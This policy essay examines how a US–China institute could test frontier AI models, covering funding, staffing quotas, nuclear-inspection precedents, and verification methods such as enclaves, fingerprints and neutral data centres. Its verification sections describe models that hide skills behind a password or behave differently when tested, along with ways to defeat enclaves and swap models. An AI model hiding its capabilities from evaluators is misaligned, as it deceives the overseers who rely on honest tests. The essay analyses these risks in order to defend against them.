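The firms that build frontier models could easily pay for an institute, and they know more about testing than most governments, but they would be paying for tests of their own products. IIASA lists Google among its funders, which is harmless for research on forests, but Google's models would be among the first that an AI institute examined.

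*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) deals with the problem of control and payment inside the United States. An independent verification organisation is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. At present developers usually decide whether to invite outside testers, choose them and often pay them, so a tester who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The paper compares this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could take its securities to another.

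Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring companies to pay into a common fund. A separately governed administrator would choose the testers and pay them for completing agreed stages of work, with no bonus for a pass or for finding more faults. The administrator would not see the results, because it needs to know only that the work is done. A company could object to a tester who had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it could not pick a replacement.

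A joint institute could borrow most of this, but it could not raise money the same way, because no legislature has power over both American and Chinese companies. Each government would have to collect from its own developers or taxpayers and pass the institute a single sum. The institute would then have no financial relationship with any company whose model it tests. Beijing could probably order Chinese firms to contribute. Washington would need a new law, because existing ones do not require developers to contribute. California's 2026 law on verification organisations, for example, does not require any developer to use one.

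Other institutions rely on voluntary funding. Meta set up an irrevocable trust, initially of $130 million, to pay for the board that reviews its decisions on users' posts. The company cannot take the money back if it dislikes a ruling, but the board depends on Meta to top up the trust. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is a better model for rivals. The US government and the motor industry fund it jointly, and one committee oversees the research while another reviews the results, so that no sponsor controls either.

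Company money can, however, help a country remain a member after its government withdraws support. American corporations gave money through the National Academy of Sciences for a programme that IIASA started in 1979. The programme ended after the White House turned against IIASA, but some of the same companies helped to maintain the American membership. An AI institute could accept company donations to its reserve for a similar emergency, as long as donors had no say in when the reserve was spent.

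Board seats for developers are harder to justify, because each developer would in practice add a vote for its home country and would learn about weaknesses in its competitors' models. Companies could object that they own the models and will not submit them to a body they have no part in running. A technical panel would partly address this objection. Kalkar and colleagues would let companies advise on how to specify a test, but not vote on who carries it out.

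### Rules for leaving

The charter should separate access from membership. Either side could suspend access to its models at once, but it would have to give a year's notice before it stopped paying and gave up its seat. A government that suspected a leak would cut off access the same day, whatever notice the charter required, and a rule against doing so would only discourage it from joining. A year is about what past cases needed. IIASA's American supporters found a new member in nine months, and CERN gave Russian scientists almost a year's warning.

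A government should also be able to leave and later return. IIASA let one American academy replace another and accepted reduced payments for years, so Washington could return to an institute that still had an American seat. An AI institute could keep an absent member's seat open, without voting rights, for at least eight years, which is as long as an American president can normally serve and slightly longer than the White House stayed away from IIASA.

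The reserve should cover a year without one of the two main payers. Under IIASA's formula, each power would pay $20 million of a $60 million annual budget, so the institute would need a reserve of $20 million. A 10% surcharge on everyone's dues would raise that in a little over three years. If the two powers were the only members and split the cost equally, losing one would leave a gap of $30 million and no other members to help fill it. The institute should keep the reserve in the host country, under an agreement that protects the money from both sides' sanctions. The charter should let the director draw on the reserve without a vote once a payment is six months late, so that the member that caused the shortage can't block the withdrawal.

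When a member leaves, secret weights are the easiest item to settle, provided that they have never left their owner's control. The departing member has nothing to retrieve if testers only ever used its model in its home country, but if the institute holds a copy of the weights, it can only promise to delete them.

A departing member cannot usefully return the other side's test tasks, because its staff will already have seen them and its developers could train models to pass them. Both sides should assume that they won't be able to rely on shared tasks later, and should keep some of their own in reserve at home.

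Each member should keep a copy of every finished result, so that no member can erase an awkward finding by leaving. Raw logs are more dangerous because they may record exactly how someone defeated a model's safeguards. The institute could encrypt them and split the key between the two governments, so that neither could read the logs alone. A departing member could then make the logs permanently unreadable by refusing to supply its half. The institute could prevent this by splitting the key three ways, with one share for the host, and letting any two shares unlock the logs, but both rivals would then have a strong reason to put pressure on the host.

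## Should staff be hired by national quota?

Two governments could share a board equally and still distrust the institute's findings if one side's citizens ran all the tests. A national quota, which reserves a share of posts for each member's nationals or nominees, prevents this. Each government also knows that its own people are likely to notice if the other side cheats. But governments usually want to choose who fills their posts, and they may prefer a loyal official to a good tester.

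### IIASA's small quota

In the talks before 1972, the Soviet Union and its allies asked for national hiring quotas and a strong say for each member organisation in who came from its country. Western members wanted the director to do all the hiring. At the end of February 1972 the Soviets still had reservations about how the institute would approve the leaders of research projects, but they later dropped these and left the choice entirely to the director. McDonald thinks personalities made a difference, because Jermen Gvishiani had become confident that he could work with Howard Raiffa.

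The charter kept two quotas. Two thirds of the research scholars had to come from countries with a member organisation, and each member had the right to at least one scholar chosen from its own nominees. These rules were weak, and neither guaranteed equal numbers from East and West. In a staff of 60 scholars, 40 would have had to come from member countries, but the twelve members could have claimed only 12 posts for their nominees.

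Raiffa still could not recruit freely in the Soviet Union. After about six months of intense debate, he and the Soviets agreed that the Soviet member organisation would send him a list of nominees. He could turn down everyone on it, and the Soviets could then decide whether to add more names. Each side could therefore block any Soviet appointment, which let Moscow keep a dissident at home and Raiffa reject someone with no useful skills.

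He also put every researcher on a fixed-term contract. He doubted that good Westerners would take permanent jobs in Austria, and he would have had to balance any permanent Western appointments with Eastern ones without knowing which Eastern candidates would work out. The Soviets pressed for a minimum term of two years, but after several Soviet appointments went disastrously, Gvishiani accepted a shorter minimum.

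Everyone was on the same salary scale, based on French, Italian and West German pay. It was generous by British or Eastern European standards but not by American ones, so members could top up their own nationals' salaries, as the Americans, West Germans and Japanese did.

Hiring became less restricted as the two sides got used to each other. By the end of his term in 1975, Raiffa no longer had to choose Soviet staff from a restricted list, and he and his successor, Roger Levien, began to ask for particular people. Former staff helped them find and judge candidates. The members had also realised that they gained little by sending weak scientists, who did not last and brought home little useful knowledge. Heads of research institutes were still reluctant to give up their best people, so Levien invited these heads to Laxenburg to see how their own institutes could benefit.

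An AI institute could not rely on governments changing their minds in this way. The Soviet Union sent people to IIASA partly to learn, and only a good scientist could learn much there. A government might send a tester to an AI institute mainly to protect its own companies, and a mediocre tester with firm instructions could do that well. The director's right to reject nominees would therefore matter more than it did at IIASA. An anonymously marked practical exam would make rejections easier to defend.

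### Neighbours who inspect each other

The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) has much stricter quotas. Brazil and Argentina had long competed for prestige in South America, and in the 1970s and early 1980s their military governments both pursued advanced nuclear programmes, leading foreign experts to worry that one or both would build a bomb. *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) traces the agency to cautious technical contacts that began in 1974, a cooperation agreement in 1980 and the warm relationship between the civilian presidents who succeeded the generals. According to NTI, Brazilian experts visited Argentina's uranium enrichment plant in 1987, and Argentine experts visited Brazil's in 1988.

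In July 1990 the two governments asked their technical staff to write common rules for keeping track of nuclear material, and nobody mentioned a new agency. Marco Marzo, then a Brazilian official at ABACC, recalled in a 1996 talk (Institute for Science and International Security, *Afternoon Session*) that the experts had expected each country's nuclear energy commission simply to inspect the other's sites. Inspections started on that basis before the governments signed the agreement that created ABACC in July 1991.

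Argentina and Brazil each pay half of ABACC's budget, which Dunlap puts at about $5 million a year, and appoint two of the four members of its governing commission. ABACC's *Annual Report 2016* (2017) lists a permanent professional staff of six Argentines and six Brazilians. The secretary and deputy secretary, one from each country, swap jobs every year.

ABACC says it had 98 inspectors in 2025. They are not permanent staff but keep their ordinary jobs at home, and in Marzo's day their own countries kept paying their salaries. The governments suggest names, the commission approves a list, and the secretariat picks people from it for each inspection. Brazilians inspect Argentine sites, and vice versa. Marzo said that ABACC tried to pair an expert in nuclear accounting with someone who knew how to design or operate the type of plant being inspected, because that person would be more likely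 to spot an undeclared change.

*30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021) describes how an inspection works. Officials at the headquarters in Rio de Janeiro first brief the inspectors on the site and any unresolved discrepancies. At the site, the inspectors compare the operator's records with the country's reports, count and weigh nuclear material, take samples and check container seals. They write down their own conclusions before headquarters reviews the results. If the staff cannot explain a discrepancy, they report it to the commission, which informs the government concerned. Laboratories in the inspectors' country usually analyse the samples, so the inspected country does not test its own material.

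ABACC's paired posts also help it keep surprise visits secret. From 1995 it made unannounced inspections of a Brazilian enrichment plant on a navy base, where the operator could delay the inspectors for no more than two hours. Marzo's Argentine counterpart arranged these visits, and Marzo, as a Brazilian, did not learn the date until afterwards.

An operator once refused to give inspectors some information. ABACC's secretary faxed the four commissioners, and the news passed through the foreign minister to the country's president, who ordered the people responsible to cooperate. ABACC had the information a week later. Marzo contrasted this with the IAEA, where a complaint might have to wait three months for the next board meeting.

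At ABACC, national loyalty gives inspectors a reason to be strict, as long as they inspect only the other country. An Argentine who inspects a Brazilian plant wants to know if Brazil is making a bomb, but an Argentine who found something suspicious at home might be tempted to keep quiet. ABACC therefore has less reason than IIASA's director had to worry about which government its staff answer to.

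ABACC carried out more than 3,200 inspections in its first 30 years, according to Marzo and colleagues, and another 119 in 2025. NTI notes that an annual report released in 2015 found no sign that Brazil or Argentina had diverted nuclear material. In 1996 Marzo did not know how the system would cope if relations between the two countries went bad. Relations have since been poor at times, most recently between Presidents Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Javier Milei, but the inspections have continued.

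However, this record is weaker evidence that joint inspectors catch cheating than the number of inspections suggests. Both governments had committed to peaceful use before they founded ABACC, so the inspectors may have had nothing to find. Two rivals could also agree to inspect each other leniently. The IAEA makes this harder because it has inspected the same sites since 1994 and reached its own conclusions. The United States and China would have no such outside check on an AI institute unless they created one.

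ABACC's two planning directors told Dunlap in 2014 that the agency had needed compatible technical systems, political and military confidence, and both sides' willingness to accept strict inspection. One of them, Sonia Fernández Moreno, doubted that the model would take hold elsewhere, because trust in South America had grown first among the engineers. American and Chinese AI researchers often know each other's work well, but their governments have much less confidence in each other than Brazil's and Argentina's had by 1991.

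### The right to refuse an inspector

The IAEA hires its own inspectors. Under its statute, it should hire first for competence and integrity, then recruit from as many countries as possible. The statute also forbids staff to take instructions from governments. But a state can refuse a particular inspector, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the director general can take the matter to the IAEA's board.

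A state may have a fair reason to refuse an inspector, such as suspecting them of spying, but Iran went much further. On 16 September 2023 it told the IAEA it was withdrawing its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran withdraws further IAEA inspector designations*. Together with an earlier withdrawal, this removed about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran, including experts on enrichment. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, strongly condemned the decision but acknowledged in an IAEA statement that Iran's safeguards agreement formally permitted it.

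The United States, Britain, France and Germany protested three days later in the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement on Iran's De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors* (2023). The following June the IAEA's board urged Iran to take the inspectors back. Iran refused, and Grossi told Reuters that "this ship has sailed", as Israel National News reported. Iran had weakened the inspections without having to end them or break its agreement.

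The agency's later loss of access had other causes. After Israel and the United States attacked Iran, the agency withdrew all its inspectors for their safety by the end of June 2025, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation (IAEA, 2025). As of 19 November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces military threats (Associated Press, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is*).

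An AI institute would probably have to offer a similar right to refuse testers, since neither power would let someone it suspected of spying near a secret model. But the charter could cap that right, perhaps by letting each government refuse up to one tester in ten, without giving a reason but only before a test begins. The cap should apply separately to each speciality, because Iran did so much damage by removing inspectors who understood enrichment. If the institute had 20 cyber testers, a government could refuse only two of them. It could still turn others away, but it would be breaking the charter.

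### What to borrow for AI

For tests of secret models, the best starting point is ABACC's crossed inspections, in which Brazilian inspectors check Argentine facilities and vice versa. A Chinese tester has good reason to search hard for dangerous abilities in an American model, and vice versa. But either tester might also exaggerate, because a bad result could hurt a competitor. Each evaluation should therefore have two leads, one from each side, who agree on the plan in advance and both have access to the results.

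Two leads will sometimes disagree, so the posts that settle disagreements should go to people from third countries. The director could propose seven candidates for each post and let each government strike up to three. At least one candidate would always be left, so neither government could keep the post empty. Finding seven good candidates might be harder than choosing among them, because many experienced testers work for American companies or for the institutes of American allies, and Beijing would probably strike them first.

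Pay would be a bigger problem than it was at IIASA. Leading AI companies pay some researchers millions of dollars a year. Even if the institute's top salary were $200,000 and a typical recruit could earn only $600,000 at a company, matching company pay for 30 people would cost an extra $12 million a year, a fifth of a $60 million budget. If each government topped up its own nationals' pay, testers would also depend on their home government for two thirds of their income. It would be safer for the governments to pay the money into a common fund and for the institute to fix each person's full salary for the whole contract. ABACC's permanent officers earned about twice the usual salary for similar jobs at home, which Marzo said was partly meant to make them independent.

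ABACC's practice of borrowing inspectors for a few days would not suit an AI institute. A tester who went straight back to a national laboratory could tell its developers how a rival's model works and which test tasks to prepare for. Contracts of about four years, with an early trial period, would be better. They should not be renewable, so that nobody has to please a government to keep the job.

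Staff would still need jobs after leaving the institute, and someone who hopes to join a company next year may judge its model leniently now. The institute could keep departing testers on full pay for six months without access to new material, and bar testers from discussing jobs with a developer while they are testing its model. A longer ban on joining developers would be hard to enforce on anyone returning to Silicon Valley, because California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. Governments that lend staff should also promise in writing to take them back at the same grade, whatever their findings. The institute could not force a government to keep that promise, but it could stop accepting nominees from one that broke it.

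### A ten-person team

Suppose the institute tests whether a secret American model can carry out cyberattacks. The team has three Americans, three Chinese and four people from third countries.

| Post | People | Power to block | Way to bias the result | What they could leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | 1 American, 1 Chinese | Either can reject the plan | Push for easy or hard tasks | Plan, attacks, results |
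| American engineers | 2 | Only if Washington recalls them | Make little effort to draw out the model's skills | Tasks and attacks |
| Chinese engineers | 2 | Only if Beijing recalls them | Slip hints into the instructions | Tasks, attacks and the model's weaknesses |
| Referee | 1, third country | Can stop a test if one lead agrees | Favour one lead in disputes | Plan, attacks, results |
| Checkers | 2, third country | Can delay a result | Accept or reject doubtful successes | Attacks they check |
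| Log keeper | 1, third country | Can withhold logs | Delete or alter logs | Little, if the logs are encrypted |

The two pairs of engineers work separately on the same 100 tasks, with equal time and equipment. The Chinese pair gets the model to complete 34 tasks and the American pair 22, including 18 that both pairs get it to complete. If the team reported the average, 28, the Americans could lower it to 17 by not trying. So the team counts every task that at least one pair gets the model to complete, which gives 34 + 22 − 18 = 38. If the Americans made no effort, the score would be 34.

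This method gives the Chinese pair a reason to inflate its total, but false successes are fairly easy to catch. The checkers repeat the model's recorded commands on a fresh copy of the network and read the instructions for hints. If they find that the engineers gave away the answer in two of the 16 tasks that only the Chinese pair completed, the score drops to 36. Each pair also keeps a digital fingerprint of its logs, so the log keeper cannot change them unnoticed. The method works less well for tests of safeguards, because people have to judge whether an answer is harmful, and checkers cannot settle that by rerunning a command.

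Either lead can hold up the plan, but once the test has started, neither can stop it without the agreement of the other lead or the referee. A government could still recall its three people. If the charter required equal numbers on every team, a recall would end the test, making the quota another veto. The charter should instead give each side a right to its places and let the test continue if a side leaves its places empty. Washington could stop this particular test more simply by cutting off access to the model.

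Balancing the number of staff from each country does little to prevent leaks. All nine staff other than the log keeper would see at least some successful attacks, and three of them are Chinese. The institute could vet staff and limit what each one sees, but a person can memorise an attack method. Replacing the two Chinese engineers with people from third countries would leave only one Chinese staff member who had seen the attacks. It would also remove the two testers with the strongest reason to find out what the American model can do.

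## How can a rival's model be tested without exposing its secrets?

Nobody can make a tester forget an attack, so the safest plan is to show people as little as the test allows. The developer wants to keep its weights secret, along with the code that runs them, which may contain techniques its competitors have not discovered. The evaluators want to keep their test questions secret because a developer that saw them could train its model to do badly on those tasks, or to behave safely only on them, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). Some questions also contain dangerous knowledge, and the full set would show a rival how much a government's weapons experts know.

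Secret questions can also be a tool for spying. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives the example of a government that checks whether a rival's military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. The answer would expose a weakness in the rival's forces. The developer therefore needs some assurance about questions it cannot read.

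### What each level of access allows

A tester with black-box access can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. If the model writes a working attack, the tester knows that it can. A failure proves much less, because a better prompt or more attempts might have worked, or a filter outside the model might have blocked the answer. With white-box access, a tester can read and alter the weights and watch the model's internal calculations, but could also steal the model. Developers can offer several levels of access between these two.

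| Access | What a tester can do | What a tester can conclude | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | The model can do at least this much with its safeguards on | A rival could train its own model on the answers |
| Black-box, safeguards off | The same, without filters or refusals | What someone who stole the model could get from it | The same, plus the release of dangerous answers |
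| Retraining at a distance | Train a copy on new examples without seeing its weights | Whether extra training brings out more skill | Clues about how the model learns |
| White-box | Read and alter the weights | Whether there are signs of hidden skills, though current methods can miss them | Theft of the model |

A developer could train its model to hide its hacking skills unless the prompt contains a password. If the password is eight random lower-case letters, a black-box tester has about 209 billion possibilities to try. Retraining the model might bring the skills out, but Harack and colleagues warn that a well-locked model might show no trace of them for the training to strengthen. White-box access offers the best chance of finding hidden skills, but researchers don't yet understand models well enough to be sure that one has none. A model may also behave differently when it recognises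 a test, even if its developer never intended that.

Deep access is therefore valuable, but rivals would find it hard to arrange. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, Scher and Thiergart (2024) note that effective tests may require retraining a model or examining its internal workings. Both are much harder to do securely than asking it a fixed list of questions.

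### Testing through the developer's interface

In the simplest arrangement, the model stays on the developer's servers. The institute's staff send it tasks over the internet and score the answers on their own machines. Export rules restrict this less than they restrict moving the model's weights abroad, and evaluators can start as soon as they have an account.

The developer could cheat by connecting the institute to a weaker or more cautious model than the one its customers use. If the model is already on sale, the institute can check by repeating some tests through ordinary customer accounts, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. Suppose the model answers 74% of 1,000 harmless questions correctly through the institute's official account and 80% through accounts that staff opened under other names. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points, so the developer would have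 to explain the difference. This check does not work for unreleased models. It would also fail to detect that the developer had weakened only the model's hacking skills, unless staff ran some of the hacking tasks through the ordinary accounts too.

The developer could also copy the questions, because they reach its servers in readable form. To detect copying, the institute could plant a few traps, such as a question that mentions a made-up chemical. If the developer's next model could reproduce the chemical's name, the developer had probably trained it on the test. A careful developer would find and remove the traps, so the institute should assume that it can use each secret question only once. With 1,000 questions and 100 in each test, it would run out after ten tests.

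The evaluators could cheat too, by collecting the model's answers to train another model at home. The developer can limit the number of prompts and check for suspicious ones, but checking requires it to read the institute's questions. This arrangement therefore suits questions that the institute can easily replace, but not a classified set on biological weapons.

### Testing on the developer's premises

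The evaluators could instead travel to the developer and work in a locked room, on computers with no outside connection. The developer's engineers load the model, and the evaluators bring their questions on an encrypted drive. The two teams run the test together, agree on a sheet of results and watch each other erase or destroy the drives before anyone leaves.

Companies have accepted similar visits before. Harack and colleagues point out that Microsoft and Huawei have let governments examine their source code in tightly controlled rooms. The main weakness of such visits is that the code examined may not be the code in use. At the end of the 2010s, the oversight board of Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain was still reporting that engineers could not be sure the code they had examined was the code running in British networks.

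An AI developer could undermine a test by loading the wrong model, or by recording the questions with a hidden camera or software on the computers. The evaluators can make rigging the computers riskier by choosing which ones to use at random. If the developer provides ten identical machines and has rigged one, evaluators who pick one at random have a 90% chance of getting a clean one. If it has rigged all ten, they might find out by taking one apart. But the developer owns the building, and the evaluators cannot search all of it.

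The developer has to worry about a visitor who photographs a screen, brings malicious software on the drive or has a good memory. Searches and a fresh computer for each visit would stop the first two, but the risk from a visitor's memory depends on who the visitors are.

Despite these risks, visits have a big advantage. If a test produces an odd result, the evaluators can ask for another run, or ask the developer's engineers to retrain a copy while they watch. Scher and Thiergart see inspectors as a fallback that is better than companies' own reports, but doubt it will be easy to give inspectors enough access without creating a security risk. There is some precedent for accepting that risk. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that states let inspectors and their equipment come physically close to nuclear secrets.

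### Testing in a secure enclave

A secure enclave is isolated computing equipment on which people can test a model without copying it out. Some recent AI chips have the necessary features built in, under the name "confidential computing". A test would go roughly like this:

1. Both sides read the test program and agree on exactly what it may output.
2. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Each side checks the signature on its own computers.
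3. The developer sends its weights and the evaluators send their questions, both encrypted. Each side releases its decryption key only to that chip.
4. The chip runs the test and keeps the data encrypted in memory, so that the machine's owner cannot read it.
5. Only the agreed result comes out, and the machine erases everything else.

If the method works, each side sees only the result but can be certain that the right program ran on the right data. Lawfare made the same point in April 2026 about computations that would let the United States and China check compliance with an AI treaty without giving up their secrets.

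*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes what is probably the first trial to combine one organisation's secret weights with another's secret questions. Google worked with Singapore's AI safety institute, the benchmark organisation MLCommons, the privacy software group OpenMined and AVERI, an institute for AI verification. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on some of the private questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The test ran on an Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud.

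This is good evidence that the method works between willing partners, but little evidence that it would work between rivals, because Google was both the developer and the owner of the machine. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not design the H100's protection to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they fitted less than $1,000 of equipment between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the secret keys that such guarantees depend on. A state with the machine in its own building could do at least as well. It might not even have to open the case, because measuring a chip's power use a thousand times a second can also leak data.

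The evaluators' best way to cheat is to write a program that smuggles out part of the model disguised as test scores. Both sides can prevent most of this by reading the program and limiting its output. A test that produces one yes or no for each of 100 tasks releases 100 bits. The weights of a two-terabyte model contain 16 trillion bits, so copying them all this way would take 160 billion tests. But a single bit is enough to answer the question about camouflage. The developer could ask a third country's experts to read the secret questions first, or refuse the test, although refusing one that later proved harmless would make it look bad.

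The chip's manufacturer could cheat both sides. Chinese officials would have reason to suspect a hidden weakness in an Nvidia chip, as would American officials with a Huawei chip. Nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. The institute could run each test on both makes and compare the scores, which would expose a chip rigged to give false results. But the weights would then be at risk from two manufacturers instead of one.

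An enclave is also rigid. The program has to mark the answers itself, and the automatic judges in the allied network's tests often disagreed with human markers. Retraining the model or trying a new line of attack would need a far more complicated program. Scher and Thiergart suggest the two sides might jointly build an AI system to do this work inside the enclave and report only its conclusion. But a system capable enough for the job might not be trustworthy, and the model's developer could try to manipulate it.

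### Is the tested model the one in use?

A fair test is of little use if the developer then deploys a different model. The usual safeguard is a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, a short string calculated from a file by a standard formula. With SHA-256, a common formula, "hello" gives a 64-character string starting with 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one starting with 185f8db3. A two-terabyte model also gives 64 characters, and changing any one of its weights gives a completely different string. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the model.

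Suppose a developer records its model's fingerprint with the institute on 1 March. On 10 March the evaluators calculate the fingerprint of the model they have been given, find that it matches and run their tests. In June, inspectors choose one of the developer's servers and calculate the fingerprint of the model on it. If all three fingerprints match, the model on the server has the same weights as the one the developer recorded and the one the evaluators tested.

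A mismatch is harder to interpret, because developers often change a model between outside testing and release, and a harmless correction alters the fingerprint as completely as training in cyberattacks would. Tamper-proof records of every change would help, because an inspector could use them to check whether the new model is the old one with only small changes. Scher and Thiergart say that such records are common in other software but not yet secure enough for this purpose.

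A match can also mislead, because the same weights can do much more with better tools, more time to work on a problem or different standing instructions. A developer can also store the results of later training in a small separate file, leaving the original weights unchanged. The fingerprint should therefore cover the whole package of weights, code, instructions and tools. Even then, a match would show only that the company deployed what the institute had tested, and the package could still contain a model with a secret password.

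The developer knows the right string, so it could also program a server to return it while running another model. To detect this, Harack and colleagues propose sending each server a fresh puzzle that it can solve quickly enough, perhaps within 50 milliseconds, only if the right model is already in its memory. A neutral data centre with a copy of the model would check the answers, though nobody has yet designed a suitable puzzle.

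*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sets out another approach, in which devices record what passes through a data centre's network cables. The company commits to those records before it knows which ones the checkers will want. The checkers then draw a random sample and examine it on isolated computers. If the company had used a different model for 1% of its work, a sample of 300 records would have a 95% chance of including at least one false record.

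None of this helps with a model that the developer never declares. AI companies use some models only internally, and these may include the most capable ones. The IAEA's nuclear inspectors had a similar problem. Their original system concentrated on the sites that countries had declared and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, according to Baker. Amodo, which is building verification tools, wants companies to be able to prove that the model they use for internal research has passed certain tests, but that proof covers only the computers they disclose. To find models running on other computers, governments would depend on spies and informers. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes whistleblower protection among its methods. Scher and Thiergart observe that a powerful model is fairly easy to notice from outside if a company sells it widely, but not if the company uses it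 for AI research or cyberattacks.

### A data centre that both sides have checked

Harack and colleagues combine several of these methods in a design with two data centres, one belonging to the developer and the other in a neutral country under neutral management. Inspectors from both sides examine the equipment in each centre before it starts work, then monitor it with cameras and other sensors, which should detect tampering without revealing what the chips are calculating.

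The equipment in the developer's data centre produces fingerprints of the weights, code, inputs and outputs it handles. The evaluators see the fingerprints but not the data. When they want to run a check, the developer sends the encrypted data to the neutral centre. An enclave there confirms that the data match the earlier fingerprints, runs the secret tests and releases the result. The machines then erase both sides' material. Nothing enters or leaves the neutral centre unless both sides agree, and each might keep the right to wipe or destroy its memory in an emergency.

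The fingerprints could come from the chips' existing security features or from separate recorders on the network cables. The recorders are simpler devices, so the two countries could build them together in older factories, and Harack and colleagues think this might take as little as several months of concentrated work. Using both would be safer. If a cheat had a 20% chance of defeating one and a 5% chance of defeating the other, and the two were independent, the chance of defeating both would be 1%. However, government hackers who had got past one might well know how to get past the other.

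If an automatic test gave a suspicious result, a human assessor could enter the neutral centre, look at the parts of the data that both sides had agreed to show, and send out a single yes or no. The study suggests low-tech signals, such as a flag visible from far outside the building. Nobody could erase the secrets from the assessor's memory afterwards. A mild precaution would be to ban assessors from working for a government or a leading AI company for some years. An extreme one would be to isolate them for years, which the study considers unworkable in most cases.

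The design has two serious gaps. First, it cannot by itself check a model that uses outside tools such as the internet, because data could leak through them. A hacking test on a small imitation network could run entirely inside the centre, but testing an agent that books real flights would need an outside connection. The second and larger gap is security. Harack and colleagues write that the main technical obstacles to building the centre are security problems with no publicly known robust solution, and that no civilian AI data centre is thought able to withstand a serious attack by a capable state. The centre would hold the secrets of two such states, and each would have a strong motive to steal the other's.

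Another option is to fit a small secure processor beside each AI chip and seal both in a case that destroys the chip if someone opens it. Such devices could show that a developer had run agreed tests at regular intervals during training, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

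Their survey also estimates how long other methods would take. Companies could report their own results within a year, but this gives very little confidence. Proving that a developer had trained, tested and deployed the same model would take one to four years, which means between late 2025 and late 2028. The Google trial fits that forecast for a basic version. According to the survey, proving that testers have brought out everything a model can do may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems. Better hardware would not solve that problem.

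The newest proposal, a paper that Shih and colleagues published on 24 November 2026, matters partly because it has American, Chinese and European authors. It draws lessons from past cooperation, examines how to turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check, and discusses three groups of methods for checking them: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Visits by evaluators seem to belong in the first group, cryptographic methods in the second, and specially equipped chips and data centres in the third. The paper treats the three groups as complementary, and says that the methods vary in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with governments and companies. It shows that researchers from the rival countries can agree on a list of methods, though neither government has endorsed the list.

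| Part | How mature it is | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tests through an interface | In everyday use | Proof of which model is answering |
| Visits to the developer | Possible now, with precedents in other software | Protection against hidden recording and good memories |
| Fingerprint of a file | Routine | Proof that a running server is using that file |
| Enclave on a single chip | Tried in 2026 with a small model | Resistance to physical attack by a state |
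| Enclave across many chips | Advertised by Nvidia for its Blackwell chips | A trial with a frontier model |
| Network recorders | Designed from familiar technology | Equipment that both sides trust, working at full scale |
| Neutral data centre checked by both sides | Nobody is known to have built one | Security against two capable states |
| Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a secret calculation was correct | Experimental | Much lower computing costs |

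### What happened with nuclear warheads

Nuclear scientists faced the same problem first. To verify that a country is dismantling a warhead, an inspector must confirm that a container holds one, but the warhead's radiation would reveal details of its design. Their solution was an information barrier, a device or procedure that releases only an agreed answer about a secret object.

Viktor Mikhailov, who had led the Soviet team at the Nevada test in 1988 and was now Russia's atomic energy minister, launched the Trilateral Initiative in 1996 with the American energy secretary and the head of the IAEA. They wanted the agency's inspectors to be able to confirm that plutonium from old weapons was not going back into new ones. Detectors would measure the radiation from a closed container and pass the readings to a computer in a shielded box. The computer would check whether the container held plutonium,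 whether it was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount. The inspector would see only green or red lights.

The technology worked. At Los Alamos in 2000, American scientists demonstrated a system of this kind to Russian visitors with a real weapon component, and a Russian weapons laboratory later built its own. By 2002 the three parties had also drafted most of a model legal agreement, but neither government signed one. They had not settled how long the material should stay under inspection, and interest faded after Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin left office.

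The UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, looked at whether a country without nuclear weapons could help verify that a warhead had been dismantled. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars Norway from acquiring weapon designs and Britain from helping it do so. In a 2009 exercise the two countries swapped roles. Norwegians played the country dismantling a warhead and the British played the inspectors, with radioactive cobalt standing in for plutonium. The two countries also designed and built a simple information barrier together, which correctly recognised the cobalt. They found it harder to prove that nobody had altered the equipment while the inspectors were out of the room.

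No government has adopted either system for routine inspections, mainly because no treaty has required it. The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow limited missiles, bombers and the warheads ready for use on them, but did not require anyone to verify that a warhead had been taken apart. An AI enclave could likewise work and still go unused because no agreement requires it, though a joint institute would at least use it regularly.

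The warhead problem was easier in some ways. The barrier's designers had only three fixed questions to cover, and they could use simple electronics that both sides could inspect. An AI test may involve thousands of questions and run on chips like the H100, which has 80 billion transistors. With either method, though, a cheat can submit the wrong object for testing. A lump of weapons-grade plutonium would turn the barrier's lights green even if it had never been part of a warhead. One remedy is to compare each object's readings with those of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, much as inspectors would compare a model's fingerprint with the one on record.

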